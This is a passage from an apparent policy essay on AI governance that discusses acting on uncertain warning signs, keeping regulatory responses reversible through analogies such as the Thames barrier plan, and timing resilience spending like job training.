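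Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking several imperfect signs at once, much more often than once a year. Companies can also act before they are sure. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had passed the company's threshold for help with biological and similar weapons, but it couldn't rule that out and applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Each false alarm wastes resources, which is a reason to prefer responses that take few resources when signs are uncertain and to keep more demanding ones for signs that several measures confirm.

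### Mistakes that early action makes permanent

Acting early can also lock in a bad decision, as Nigeria's first mobile money rules did. A trigger doesn't remove the Collingridge dilemma, because the government still has to write the response in advance.

The Thames plan limits this danger by separating what the agency must do early from what it can leave open. Reserving land for a future barrier keeps the option open and, unlike building the barrier, is cheap and easy to undo. For AI, the equivalent is to give a regulator the power and staff to inspect, while leaving the detailed duties to rules that it can change. Amodei's outline has some of this flexibility, since an agency could lengthen the wait. A power to shorten it, or an expiry date that forces lawmakers to review it, would also help if 90 days turned out to add little safety.

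Resilience spending can also depend on the order and timing of the stages. Working backups are useful whatever happens, but training thousands of people for a particular job makes sense only if AI won't soon do that job. Waiting does less harm with job training than with hacking, because officials can adjust the courses as employment changes, provided somebody collects the figures.
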